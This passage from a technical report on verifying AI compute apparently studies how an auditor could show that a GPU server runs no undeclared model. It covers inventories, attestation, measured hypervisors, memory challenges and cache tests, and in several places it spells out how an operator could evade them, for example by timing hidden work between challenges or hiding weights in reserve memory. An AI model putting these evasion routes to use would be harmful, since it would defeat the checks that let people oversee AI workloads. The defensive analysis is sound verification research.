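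| 2 system drives, 1.92 TB each | Stores one | Nothing assumed | Serial numbers and count |
| 8 data drives, 3.84 TB each | Stores one | Nothing assumed | Serial numbers and count |
| Onboard network port and any optional card | No, but they carry data | Nothing assumed | Cables and count |
| Empty slots and unlisted boards | Unknown | Nothing | Everything |

The table assumes that drives cannot authenticate themselves. Some may be able to, and the auditor should use that evidence where it exists. The cryptographic evidence is strongest for the GPUs, which matter most for running a large model quickly, but the auditor still relies on inspection to establish that no other GPUs are present.

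### The silent-device problem

A device that responds to a request proves that it exists, but the inventory can miss devices that don't respond. Responses therefore establish a minimum number of devices but no maximum, so the inventory has the same completeness problem as the declaration.

In Nvidia's GB200 switch units, a component can easily go unreported because the outside verifier deals only with the management controller, which gathers the components' reports. When the verifier asks what it can attest, the controller returns a list of five components. Each component signs its own measurements, but these signatures can't show that the list is complete. A modified controller could drop a component from the list, though the controller's own firmware measurement might then expose the change. A card that the controller was never designed to recognise would be missing from the list without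 any tampering.

The same thing happens inside a CVM, where software can count only the devices that the hypervisor exposes to it. Nvidia's topology check should detect if one of the expected eight GPUs is missing. If the operator assigned a ninth GPU to another virtual machine, the check would have nothing to compare it with.

In Schambach and colleagues' design, a central service marks each confidential virtual machine (CVM) and its GPUs as attested, which prevents anyone from running two copies under one CVM's identity. This protection covers only CVMs that contact the service. A hidden CVM doesn't have to contact it, because it can run without the secrets the service hands out.

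### Counts, seals and records

The simplest remedy is to inspect the hardware physically. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries register their AI chips and that inspectors use unique identifiers to check a random sample. They think these checks could begin within a year, but expect remote methods built into chips to take at least two years.

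Sampling from the register tests whether the listed chips exist. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to choose servers on the data-centre floor, open them, and look up each part in the register.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and the operator has added an undeclared GPU to each of 12 servers. Inspectors who open 100 servers at random have about a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 12. For a 95 per cent chance, they have to open about 275. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise the extra GPU and that the operator can't remove it before they arrive. The auditor can test the first assumption with a positive control, by having a colleague install an unlisted card in one server beforehand and checking whether the team reports it.

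A count goes out of date as soon as someone can open the server again. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident seals, cameras pointed at the chips, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building, all of which have precedents in arms control. Seals and cameras can help show that the hardware hasn't changed since the count, but they can't correct a count that missed the ninth GPU. The auditor also has to trust the cameras, so inspectors have good reason to install their own.

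Purchase and shipping records give the auditor evidence that originates outside the operator's control. An invoice for nine GPUs conflicts with an inventory of eight, even if the ninth never responds to a request. Scher and Thiergart propose documenting every transfer from the factory onward and note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Such records are reliable only if suppliers are honest and no chips leave the system through resale or smuggling. They are also weaker for older hardware, since millions of AI chips already existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central tracking for them.

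Factory imaging adds a record of what the server contained before anyone could use it. In 2024, Apple described doing this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple said it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. It checks the server again on arrival at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the server's certificate only after these checks, and a customer's device requires that certificate before sending any data.

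Apple's case shows that a large company can include imaging in normal production. But Apple designs the servers, runs them and manages the inspection, so an outside auditor would want to take the images itself or at least keep them independently. Apple's imaging also has a different purpose from an audit's, which is to protect customers from altered servers that might receive their data. A server that Apple never enrolled in the service would need no certificate.

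An image of a circuit board also can't show what is inside a chip. Scanning a chip and checking its layout against the published design would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues list that comparison as a problem that still needs research.

### Proofs of location

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation scheme does not establish which of two data centres with identical servers a GPU is in. If an operator can answer attestation requests from anywhere, a GPU in an undeclared building could supply the evidence for one that the auditor believes is in the declared rack.

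One proposed remedy measures how long a chip takes to answer servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server's query is at most about 200 kilometres away. The operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

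Scher and Thiergart call the method fairly imprecise. It could detect a chip that had moved to another continent, but it would be much less useful for telling apart two buildings in the same city, and it would not identify a server in a room. It also depends on the chip's private key never having left the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key could answer from a machine near the measuring server while the real GPU ran elsewhere.

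Some systems already include location in their signed records. In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) describe one built at Nokia Bell Labs that records a CVM's location when it starts and includes it in a certificate that third parties can check. Their location method is only a proof of concept, and they leave its accuracy to future work, so the recorded location could be wrong even though the signature protects it from later changes.

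Scher and Thiergart discuss protecting the key by adding a secure processor beside the AI chip and enclosing both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Inspectors would still have to find those chips first, because a location proof also requires the chip to respond.

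### Dependence on the chip makers

Every cryptographic entry in the inventory ultimately relies on a hardware manufacturer. Nvidia's switch units contain security chips that sign firmware measurements, and for these chips Nvidia (2026) supports only certificates rooted in its own root certificate. For the TPMs in the same units, Nvidia delegates the final step of certification to certificate authorities at its manufacturing facilities, so a dishonest insider at one of these facilities might be able to certify a key that belongs to no real device.

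A verifier still depends on Nvidia after the GPU is manufactured, because it needs the company's approved firmware values and list of revoked certificates. Intel offers a service that can check GPU evidence locally, but it too must get both from Nvidia.

An operator with a forged or copied attestation key could report a chip that doesn't exist or pass one machine off as another. The inventory would then list eight GPUs that look genuine, one of which might be doing undeclared work at another site. Auditors could make this harder by matching the identity in each report to a serial number on the physical part, provided the manufacturer supplies a reliable record linking the two.

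Researchers have shown that physical attacks can defeat TEEs and extract the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD have said their memory encryption is not designed to resist attackers with that kind of physical access. Protection then depends on locked cages, cameras and the people who control the building, which is a problem when the operator owns the building. Gloria Z regards these attacks as relatively easy for a state trying to evade a treaty.

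Vendors fix other flaws with firmware updates. Reports include version information, so an auditor can reject a machine that hasn't installed the updates. But withdrawing trust may take time. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a security practitioner, records that vulnerable Intel SGX platforms remained trusted for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022. An update also can't replace a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip.

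Auditors could reduce their dependence on one company's keys. The ConnectX-7 accepts additional certificate chains from customers, so an auditor might add one during an inspection and use it later to recognise the same card. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* applies a similar idea to ordinary GPUs, identifying them by differences in memory timing without any vendor key.

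The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating computations on several different trusted systems, alongside physical monitoring. Cheating would then presumably require compromising more than one vendor. The repetition makes evidence about the declared work more reliable, but a hidden GPU still sends no evidence to any of the systems.

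### Hardware at undeclared sites

Even a perfect inventory of the example host would not cover a server in another building. Strict checks on known machines may encourage a cheating operator to move forbidden work to such a server, since the auditor's rules apply only where the auditor has access.

Governments can look for undeclared sites without the operator's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses unusual energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions as possible signs of a large site, but acknowledges that these methods are limited against determined concealment. Scher and Thiergart add satellite images, which can reveal construction but are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. It may even be difficult to tell a data centre from another industrial building, though its cooling equipment might help.

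Large operations are easier to find than small ones. Scher and Thiergart think searching for sites may work if the activity of concern needs more than 50,000 AI chips. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-GPU DGX H100 server, and at that rate 50,000 chips would draw roughly 64 megawatts before cooling. The hidden training run described earlier needed only 100 GPUs, which would fit in 13 servers and draw at most about 130 kilowatts. A hidden model that only answers queries might need a single GPU.

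Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and developers may soon be able to combine small sites into one training run. The supply chain for advanced chips, by contrast, has few participants. Even so, inspectors must account for almost every chip. If they tracked a million chips and lost 1 per cent, the missing chips could fill the 10,000-GPU data centre in Gloria Z's example.

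People may notice hardware that is missing from the records. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their methods for finding hidden data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. An auditor hired to examine one host will usually have none of these powers. The auditor's opinion should therefore identify that host by its parts' serial numbers and state that it covers no other machine.

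## Control what the host is able to start

Once the auditor knows what hardware the example host contains, the next task is to limit what the hypervisor can run on it. The auditor can check that the hypervisor starts only declared work, or have the operator assign so much of the machine to the audited CVM that little remains for anything else.

### Trusting the hypervisor for one thing only

Confidential computing exists so that customers don't have to trust the hypervisor. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the servers that run AI features on WhatsApp messages, explains that AMD's memory protections put the hypervisor outside a CVM's trust boundary. The main harm the hypervisor can still do is deny service. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator similarly can't access weights, keys or decrypted memory, but still controls firmware, GPU modes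 and scheduling.

That division suits a customer who wants privacy, because bad scheduling by the hypervisor slows the service without leaking anything. It is much less suitable for a completeness audit, because the auditor needs to know what the hypervisor started. Confidential mode also removes some evidence the auditor could use. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets.

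The auditor can avoid part of this conflict by trusting the hypervisor only for completeness. The hardware would still keep the weights and test questions secret from the hypervisor, so a flaw in the hypervisor could invalidate the bound on undeclared work but wouldn't expose either.

### Measuring the host

An operator could attest the hypervisor in much the same way as a CVM:

1. As the server boots, each stage of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the server's TPM accumulates the hashes in a register.
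2. The last stage is a small, published hypervisor with a fixed list of the virtual machines it may start. It refuses all others.
3. Whenever the hypervisor starts or stops a virtual machine, it writes a log entry and adds a hash of that entry to the register.
4. The auditor sends a nonce, receives the log and a signed copy of the register, recalculates the register from the log, and compares the two.

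Software can add to such a register but can't remove anything from it. Intel TDX has registers of this kind inside each CVM, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give the rule for updating them:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by new data)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. If an operator deletes a log entry, the remaining log no longer reproduces the register's value. But a start that the hypervisor never recorded leaves no trace in the register, so the auditor has to review the hypervisor's code as well as check its hash.

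Yang and colleagues' dstack-capsule applies these ideas one level up, inside a CVM. It uses Kubernetes, a common system for running software containers across many machines, which groups containers into "pods" and calls each machine a node. In dstack-capsule, a CVM acts as the node, and several pods share it.

The node starts in a setup mode. A program called the agent adds the node's identity, a public key and the agent's own configuration to one of the TDX registers. The node then admits the system components that need special privileges, such as storage and networking components. When they are in place, the cluster's controller triggers what Yang and colleagues call a privilege fuse. The agent switches an internal flag, writes a marker file that survives restarts, and stops adding to the register. From then on, the node rejects any new pod that requests privileged access, for example to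 the node's network or files. Kubernetes waits for the agent's decision before starting a pod, so no pod can skip the check.

In tests, the node rejected a pod that asked for access to its network, and a restart did not return it to setup mode. The agent decided in under 5 milliseconds, though the user waited about 1.2 seconds for the refusal. The platform used 793 MB of memory, plus about 2 MB for each idle pod. A rival design that gives each pod its own CVM used about 2,075 MB per pod. Yang and colleagues say they used Intel's Ice Lake processors, which are third-generation Xeons, but dstack's documentation lists only the fourth and fifth generations as supported. Someone should resolve that discrepancy before relying on the timings.

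The design leaves two large gaps in completeness. First, its threat model assumes that the operator controls the hypervisor, and nothing in the design stops the hypervisor from starting another CVM next to the node. Second, the fuse restricts pods' privileges, but the node still admits ordinary pods. A pod's identity appears in a signed report only when that pod requests one, so an undeclared pod, like an undeclared CVM, can stay out of the reports by never requesting one.

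Yang and colleagues decided against adding every pod to the register, partly because a verifier would then need the complete history of admissions. A completeness auditor wants that history. When they started 20 pods after the fuse, the register stayed identical. They counted this as a success, but it also means that the register has no record of those starts. On a host that runs one declared model for a month, the history would be short, and the agent could record every start and refuse any pod missing from a fixed list.

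The main drawback of a measured host is that it's harder to maintain. In dstack-capsule, any change to a privileged component requires the operator to restart the CVM, measure it again and trigger the fuse again. Changing a measured hypervisor would presumably require the same steps for the whole server, and the auditor would have to review each new version. Dstack-capsule also doesn't support confidential GPUs or AMD processors yet, so it couldn't run the declared model on the example host.

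### Giving the whole machine to one CVM

If the auditor can't check the hypervisor, the operator can assign all the processor cores, memory and GPUs to the audited CVM, except for a reserve of memory and processor time that the hypervisor needs to run.

Memory is the hardest part of this arrangement to fake. According to Meta, AMD's protections prevent a hypervisor from aliasing pages, or using one piece of physical memory as if it were two. A CVM that has taken 1.9 TB must therefore have 1.9 TB of real memory behind it. Intel's TDX keeps its own table of physical memory. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* includes the start-up log of a server with about 2 TB, on which about 8 GB, or 0.4 per cent, is set aside for that table.

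Processor time is easier to fake. The CVM runs on virtual cores, and the hypervisor controls when each one gets time on a real core. The hypervisor could present all 112 cores to the CVM and still pause the CVM for a few seconds to run something else. The CVM might detect these pauses by running its own tests, which the next section covers.

The auditor also needs trustworthy evidence of how many cores and how much memory the CVM received. In dstack, both figures appear in a configuration file that the host supplies. *Audit of dstack*, a 2025 code review by the security firm zkSecurity, found that dstack did not add this file to the register that records the application's settings. The developers replied that measuring the file was unnecessary. Even if that is true for privacy, a completeness auditor shouldn't accept the two figures from the file alone.

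Assigning the whole machine is expensive for an operator with spare capacity, because nobody else can use what the declared model leaves idle. The operator also has to run all its other declared work on that host inside the same CVM, so the auditor has to control what starts there. Dstack-capsule's pod controls would help with this if they recorded every start.

In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter method. Before the CVM begins work, the parties agree on a manifest that lists the participants, the software components, the channels between them and the permitted outputs. The CVM includes the manifest in its attestation, and nobody can change the manifest while the CVM is running. The method is meant to let organisations that distrust one another combine their data, but a completeness auditor also needs a fixed, attested list of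 components. In a prototype on AMD hardware, the slowdown ranged from negligible to about a factor of two, depending mainly on how the program used memory. The manifest covers only what happens inside the CVM, so the auditor would still have to account for the reserve outside it.

### Binding every GPU to an attested CVM

GPUs are the easiest resource to account for. If a GPU can belong to only one CVM at a time, and attestations show that CVMs hold all eight GPUs in the inventory at the same moment, no GPU is left for an undeclared CVM. Attestations usually establish only a minimum amount of activity, but here they also establish a maximum because the inventory fixes the number of GPUs.

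Nvidia's documents support the first assumption for the modes they list. For Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's (2025) release notes list only the two modes described earlier, ordinary confidential-computing mode and protected PCIe mode. Nvidia's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* is stricter about servers with NVSwitches, such as the example host. It requires assigning all the GPUs and switches to one CVM and says that Nvidia does not support protecting only some of them. Nvidia's verifier documentation still allows separate CVMs in the ordinary mode, so an auditor shouldn't infer from the server's hardware model that all eight GPUs are in the same CVM.

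A configuration that is "not supported" may still work, and a cheating operator can try it without Nvidia's help. The GPUs also have a third mode, with the confidential features switched off, in which a GPU can serve an ordinary virtual machine and gives no evidence of exclusive use. Lenovo Press shows that the operator can change modes from the host with a few commands. The auditor therefore needs a fresh report from every GPU showing that it is in the right mode.

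Whether several CVMs could share one GPU is less clear. In a question on Nvidia's developer forum, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that the company's first white paper on the subject showed several tenants per GPU but that the newer one apparently does not. A reply suggested that the hardware might support sharing through MIG, which divides one GPU into separate instances. The supported modes appear to exclude this for now. If Nvidia adds it, a valid GPU report will no longer show that one CVM has the whole GPU, and auditors will have to check how the operator has divided it.

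Under exclusive assignment, the operator can't lend an idle GPU to another customer. On Hopper servers, it also has to give up either speed or some protection. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs can slow the work down, so protected PCIe mode leaves it unencrypted. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise that data, though the equipment to read it may be hard to obtain. The operator might not mind this risk, since it already has the model, but the auditor's test questions travel over the same links.

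### A signed count from the processor

The processor's security firmware could provide the most direct evidence, because it takes part in creating every CVM. Meta explains that AMD's secure processor generates a separate memory key for each one. The secure processor therefore has the information to count CVMs without relying on the hypervisor's reports.

Intel's TDX report doesn't include such a count. AMD's report, as Meta describes it, doesn't either, and covers only the CVM's starting contents and the versions of the underlying firmware. AMD's firmware does give the host the number of guests it is managing, in a status reply that Linux can read. But the reply has no signature that outsiders could check, so an auditor would have to trust the operator's number.

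A useful signed report would include the auditor's nonce and the total number of CVMs created since the server booted. The number currently running would not be enough, because the operator could stop a hidden CVM before each request and restart it afterwards. Cloud companies might object that every customer could then see how busy a server is. The count would also miss ordinary virtual machines, but this matters less because an inspector with full access to the host can read their memory. Only the chip makers can add a signed count, and an auditor can't plan on having one.

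### Settings, feature flags and later changes

All of these controls rely on a hash to establish what a piece of software will do. Two audits of working systems show how that can fail.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* on a review that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out before Meta launched the service. Six consultants with access to the source code and the running machines found 28 issues, eight of them severe. The firm's later article, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), explains the most instructive ones.

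The CVM read some of its settings after the hardware had measured it. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load extra code at start-up, and the attestation would still have passed. Trail of Bits worried that such code could copy users' messages. It could also load a second model, which matters for a completeness audit because that model would run inside the audited CVM under the approved hash. Meta now allows only safe characters in these settings and blocks settings known to be dangerous.

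The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to add fake devices with access to the CVM's memory. Meta's new start-up software verifies the tables, and any tampering now changes the measurement. The tables also matter for whole-machine assignment, because a CVM that counts its own processors starts from information the hypervisor gave it.

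Another finding was that the CVMs running language models did not verify the GPUs' attestations. An attestation can prove a GPU's identity and mode, but only if something checks it. Meta's white paper now describes a start-up check that shuts the CVM down if verification fails.

The review covered little of what else Meta's servers could run. Hess and colleagues did not examine the proposed measures for hardening the host. They found three flaws that would have stopped researchers from listing every CVM image that handled users' data, and Meta fixed them. The list is useful to WhatsApp users because their phones refuse to connect to an unlisted image, but a hidden CVM that serves none of them would not need to be listed.

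zkSecurity's two consultants found similar gaps in dstack. The most relevant concerns container images, the packages of software that dstack runs. Dstack measured the file that names the images, but not the images themselves. If the file asked for the "latest" version of a package, anyone who controlled the package store could replace its contents, and the CVM would run the new software after its next restart with the same measurement as before. An operator could add a second model this way. The developers agreed to require exact image hashes in their documentation for production use, though a documented requirement still depends on someone following it. Dstack-capsule hashes each pod's specification, including the names of its images, and would presumably have the same weakness if those names could point to changing contents.

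In another case, Dstack correctly measured a script that runs before the containers start, but the key server in its default test setup never compared the measurement with an approved value. A malicious host could change the script and still receive the application's secret keys. The auditor therefore has to confirm that every measurement is checked against its approved value.

Even a thorough launch measurement doesn't show later changes. Gloria Z warns that an attacker who compromises a CVM's operating system after start-up could replace programs or alter settings without changing the launch measurement. Thijsman and colleagues similarly criticize basic CVM attestation for mostly covering the state at launch.

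Trail of Bits thinks testers would have found many of the WhatsApp issues if they had deliberately fed the system bad inputs. An auditor can use the same approach as a positive control by watching the operator change one setting, swap one container image and try to start one unlisted workload. Each attempt should either fail or produce a measurement that the auditor's software rejects.

### What a second model could still use on the example host

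| Control | What remains for a second model |
|---|---|
| Measured hypervisor with a fixed list | Anything a listed virtual machine is free to load, and the BlueField-3 cards' own processors |
| Whole machine in one CVM | The hypervisor's reserve of memory, and processor time taken from the CVM |
| All eight GPUs in one CVM | Both Intel processors, and any system memory the CVM doesn't hold |

The first row assumes that the hypervisor's code has no serious flaws, and nobody has yet shown such a hypervisor working on a server like this one. The third row is available today through protected PCIe mode, but a small model could still run on ordinary processors. The Cambridge prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second that way, or about 159,000 a day, nearly 16 times the 10,000 used earlier as an example of a serious breach.

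The larger hidden model, with 100 billion parameters, might also run acceptably without a GPU, because recent servers with two processors can read the 384 GB a second that it needed. If the operator was only going to give this model 1 per cent of the GPUs, removing all of them might therefore not slow it down at all.

Whole-machine assignment helps by leaving the host less memory. If the hypervisor keeps 64 GB, the 100 GB model no longer fits. But the operator could shrink the model to 50 GB by storing it at four bits per parameter, and it would fit again. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence that the hypervisor keeps less than 50 GB, and even then a smaller model could run in that memory.

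Restarts need attention under both arrangements. The earlier threshold allowed undeclared work equivalent to running all eight GPUs at full speed for 26 seconds a day. If the audited CVM releases its GPUs for an update and takes more than 26 seconds to prove it has them back, that gap alone exceeds the day's allowance. The auditor can ask for advance notice of restarts and watch them, or count each gap as unaccounted time.

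The claim drafted earlier for this host bounds only the memory bandwidth of its GPUs. An operator could satisfy it while running a hidden model on the Intel processors. The claim should also cap undeclared use of the processors and system memory, and the auditor will need evidence from outside the hypervisor that this cap holds.

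## Test from inside the machine for another occupant

Software inside the audited CVM can't read its neighbours' memory, but it shares physical hardware with them, so trusted code can test whether capacity the operator describes as idle is free. It can fill that capacity so that nothing else fits, or look for delays that another program would cause.

### Filling the spare memory

The example host has 228 GB of spare GPU memory, or 28.5 GB on each GPU. In a memory challenge, the auditor fills this space with random data. Later, the auditor sends a nonce and sets a deadline for returning a hash that depends on the nonce and all of the data. To load a hidden model into the space, the operator would have to move the random data elsewhere and fetch it back when a challenge arrived.

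An H200 can read 28.5 GB from its own memory in about 6 milliseconds. Fetching the same data from system memory takes about 0.45 seconds, because the link carries about 64 GB a second. A deadline between those two times exposes an operator who has moved all the data to system memory.

The operator may not need to move all of it. The 100 GB hidden model takes up only 12.5 GB on each GPU, and the operator could fetch that much back in about 0.2 seconds. The operator can leave out roughly the link's speed multiplied by the deadline without being noticed. A deadline of 100 milliseconds allows 6.4 GB per GPU, or 51 GB across the host, just enough for the hidden model at four bits per parameter. A deadline of 20 milliseconds reduces the host total to about 10 GB. Network delay from another city could take up most of that time, so the auditor would want a trusted device in the data centre to send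 the challenges and time the answers.

Random data can't be compressed, but the operator must also be unable to regenerate it. The auditor can generate the data from a short secret seed to avoid storing a second copy, but an operator who learned the seed could do the same. The auditor therefore has to send all 228 GB rather than the seed, which takes about three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The auditor should also challenge all eight GPUs at once, because if only one had to answer, the operator could retrieve its missing data through all eight links, up to eight times faster.

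This approach comes from proofs of secure erasure, developed for small embedded devices. To show that a device has kept none of its old software, a verifier fills the device's entire memory with random data and asks for a value that depends on all of it. A correct answer means that no memory was left for the old software. A memory challenge applies the same test to part of a machine's memory and repeats it to check that the space stays full.

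GPUs already erase memory for a different purpose, to keep the next user from reading old data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that in confidential mode, Nvidia's driver sends signed commands to a security engine on the GPU, which overwrites memory as the driver frees it. But the auditor has to trust Nvidia's software that the memory was erased, and a new occupant can then use that memory.

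### A trial on an H100

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built a memory challenge for auditors who can trust neither the host nor the GPU. They used an H100 and a 60 GB block of random data. To answer the challenge, the GPU ran many copies of Argon2id, a hash function that reads memory in a hard-to-predict order.

Across 550 measurements, the GPU answered more than 350 milliseconds faster when the block was in its own memory than when it was in system memory. The paper's formula for the gap, which divides the data size by the link speed, would give about 0.94 seconds at 64 GB a second. An auditor should therefore measure both response times on the actual machine before choosing a deadline.

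Monfared and colleagues then ran language models on the same GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit beside the block, so part of the block spilled into system memory and the answers became visibly slower. Smaller models caused less delay. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so a 60 GB block leaves up to 20 GB in which a model could run without displacing any of the block.

The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the language models, because challenges arrived only at random intervals of up to two minutes. It also worked over a network connection. However, Monfared and colleagues did not calculate how often the test would miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and left the choice of threshold to future work.

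They also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test. On the example host, an undeclared ninth H200 could hold the random data for one of the declared eight, which would then be free to run something else. The challenge therefore depends on an accurate inventory.

### What a memory challenge misses

A hidden model can use the memory between challenges. Monfared and colleagues draw each waiting time uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds and see no practical advantage in other schedules. An operator could exploit this schedule because the next challenge is least likely to arrive just after the last one. The chance that it arrives in the first second is 1 in 120, half the average rate.

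If the operator runs the hidden model for one second after each of 26 challenges, those runs use up the 26 seconds a day in the example threshold. The chance that a challenge interrupts at least one of them is about 20 per cent. If the auditor instead drew waiting times with the same average from an exponential distribution, the risk of a challenge would be the same at every moment, and the chance of an interruption would rise to 35 per cent. The time spent swapping data in and out raises both figures somewhat.

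To reach the 90 per cent confidence in the example claim, the auditor would need a challenge about every 11 seconds. Even at the ideal 6 milliseconds each, the challenges would take about 45 seconds a day of reading memory at full speed. That is more than the undeclared use they are meant to detect, so the auditor has to count them as declared work.

The 900 GB that the declared model occupies could also hide a second model. It includes working memory, and the amount in use rises and falls with the number and length of conversations. When traffic is low, the operator could load a second model into the unused part without overwriting the random data. The auditor could require the serving software to fill unused working memory with random data too, but would then have to trust that software to report accurately how much memory it needs.

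Comparing the entire contents of memory with the declared workload would avoid that problem. The secure processor that Scher and Thiergart discuss adding beside the AI chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory for this comparison. Baker and colleagues list a closely related open research problem, verifying where models and data are in memory when the operator may have disguised them.

The hidden model may not need to stay in GPU memory. An operator could keep its weights in system memory and send them to the GPUs a few layers at a time, overwriting each group after use. Producing nearly four tokens a second this way takes 384 GB a second of bandwidth, and the eight links can together carry up to 512 GB a second. Less than 1 GB of working space on each GPU would probably be enough, and even a 20-millisecond deadline leaves that much space. Assigning all the GPUs to the audited CVM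 prevents other virtual machines from using this method, but it doesn't prevent a second model inside that CVM from using it.

A GPU challenge also can't detect a model running on the CPUs. The auditor could fill spare system memory in the same way, but timing a hash of all of it would work poorly. The CPUs need about five seconds to read 2 TB at 384 GB a second. In that time, drives supplying 20 GB a second could return 100 GB of data missing from memory, and the hash would still arrive on time.

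A better test is a chain of small reads in which each result determines the location of the next, so that the operator can't fetch missing data in advance. If 5 per cent of the data is missing from memory, about 50 of 1,000 reads will have to go to a drive. Assuming 0.3 microseconds for a read from memory and 50 for one from a drive, the chain takes nearly 3 milliseconds, compared with about 0.3 if all the data is in memory. Reading from another server's memory might be faster than reading from a drive, so the auditor would also have to control the network. There seems to be no published trial of such a test on a server that runs large models.

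### Leaving no processor time for anything else

An auditor can also fill a GPU's processors with work. In timing-based software attestation, a verifier has an untrusted device run code that computes a checksum of itself. The code is written to run as fast as the hardware allows. If someone has altered it, or is running something else at the same time, the answer should be wrong or late.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, adapted this method from ordinary processors to an Nvidia A100. Their program uses all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors and as many registers as it can. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds, where they expect false alarms in about 0.5 per cent of runs. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop, the shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold.

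That is very sensitive, but the test covers only half a second, during which the declared model can't run. The checksum also covers at most a couple of megabytes of memory, so a hidden model could stay in the rest until the test was over. Checking one answer took 102 seconds on an Intel processor. A version that rewrites its own code as it runs makes cheating harder, but it reached only 75 per cent of the GPU's peak speed and so left some capacity free.

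Ivanov and colleagues propose keeping other programs out after the checksum as well. Their software would hold on to any threads the approved program doesn't need, and they argue that a second program would then cause a deadlock. They measured the effect on performance with matrix multiplication, a much simpler workload than serving a large model to many users.

Monfared and colleagues tested puzzles that run beside other work. On an Nvidia T4, a much smaller GPU, hash puzzles took longer when a language model using 2 GB was running, and longer still with one using 9 GB. On the H100, puzzles based on matrix multiplication slowed down more as the model got larger. These results show that a puzzle can detect a busy GPU, but a completeness audit has a harder task. The GPUs in the example host are already busy with the declared model, whose load changes from minute to minute, and the auditor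 has to detect the extra delay from a second model. The study did not test that case. Its continuous puzzles also slowed the language models noticeably, so an operator would have good reason to object.

### Looking for a neighbour in the cache

Cloud customers have faced a version of the completeness problem for years. A customer may pay for a whole server to avoid the security risks of sharing one, but have no way to check that the cloud company has kept other customers off it. *HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) mentions that NASA and Amazon spent seven months negotiating a cloud contract, partly over NASA's right to inspect the hardware.

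HomeAlone looks for neighbours in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Programs on different virtual machines compete for space in it. The test has three steps:

1. The customer's software fills part of the cache with its own data.
2. It waits, while all the customer's virtual machines avoid that part.
3. It reads the data again and measures how long this takes.

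If the data comes back slowly, something has pushed it out of the cache. The hypervisor also uses the cache, so Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the hypervisor's normal activity from another customer's. The customer running the test has to modify the operating systems of its own virtual machines, but the cloud company doesn't have to change anything or know about the test.

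In experiments on the Xen hypervisor, HomeAlone detected neighbours that used the cache substantially, and it had a modest effect on the customer's own work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbour might escape notice by working in short bursts or at a low level. They also assume a neutral provider that doesn't alter its hardware or software to defeat the test. An auditor can't assume this in a completeness audit, because the provider is the operator being audited and may be dishonest.

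The method could in principle work from inside a CVM. Gloria Z notes that memory encryption leaves access patterns visible, and encrypted virtual machines can still compete for the same cache. A language model running on the processors should also be easy to detect, because it reads all its weights for every token. But the operator controls where each virtual machine runs. The example host has two processors with separate caches, so the auditor would need test code on both. Many server processors also let the hypervisor reserve parts of the cache for particular virtual machines, which could keep the hidden model out of the part under test.

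Cache tests are less useful on the GPUs. If all eight belong to the audited CVM, no other virtual machine should be using their caches, and a second model inside the CVM would be harder to detect because the declared model already uses those caches heavily.

Network traffic can also reveal a neighbour. *Detecting Compute Cloud Co-residency with Network Flow Watermarking Techniques* describes a virtual machine that disturbs the timing of traffic from a chosen target on the same host. This technique could confirm in under 10 seconds that the two shared a machine. But an auditor would have to already suspect a hidden model to choose it as a target, and the technique would miss a model that sends nothing over the network.

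### Detecting a second copy of the same enclave

An operator could also start two copies of the approved software and declare only one. Both copies would produce the same valid measurement. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain that in Intel's SGX, only system resources limit how many copies of an enclave a host can run. Intel acknowledges that its hardware can't tell the copies apart. The researchers examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to attacks using copies.

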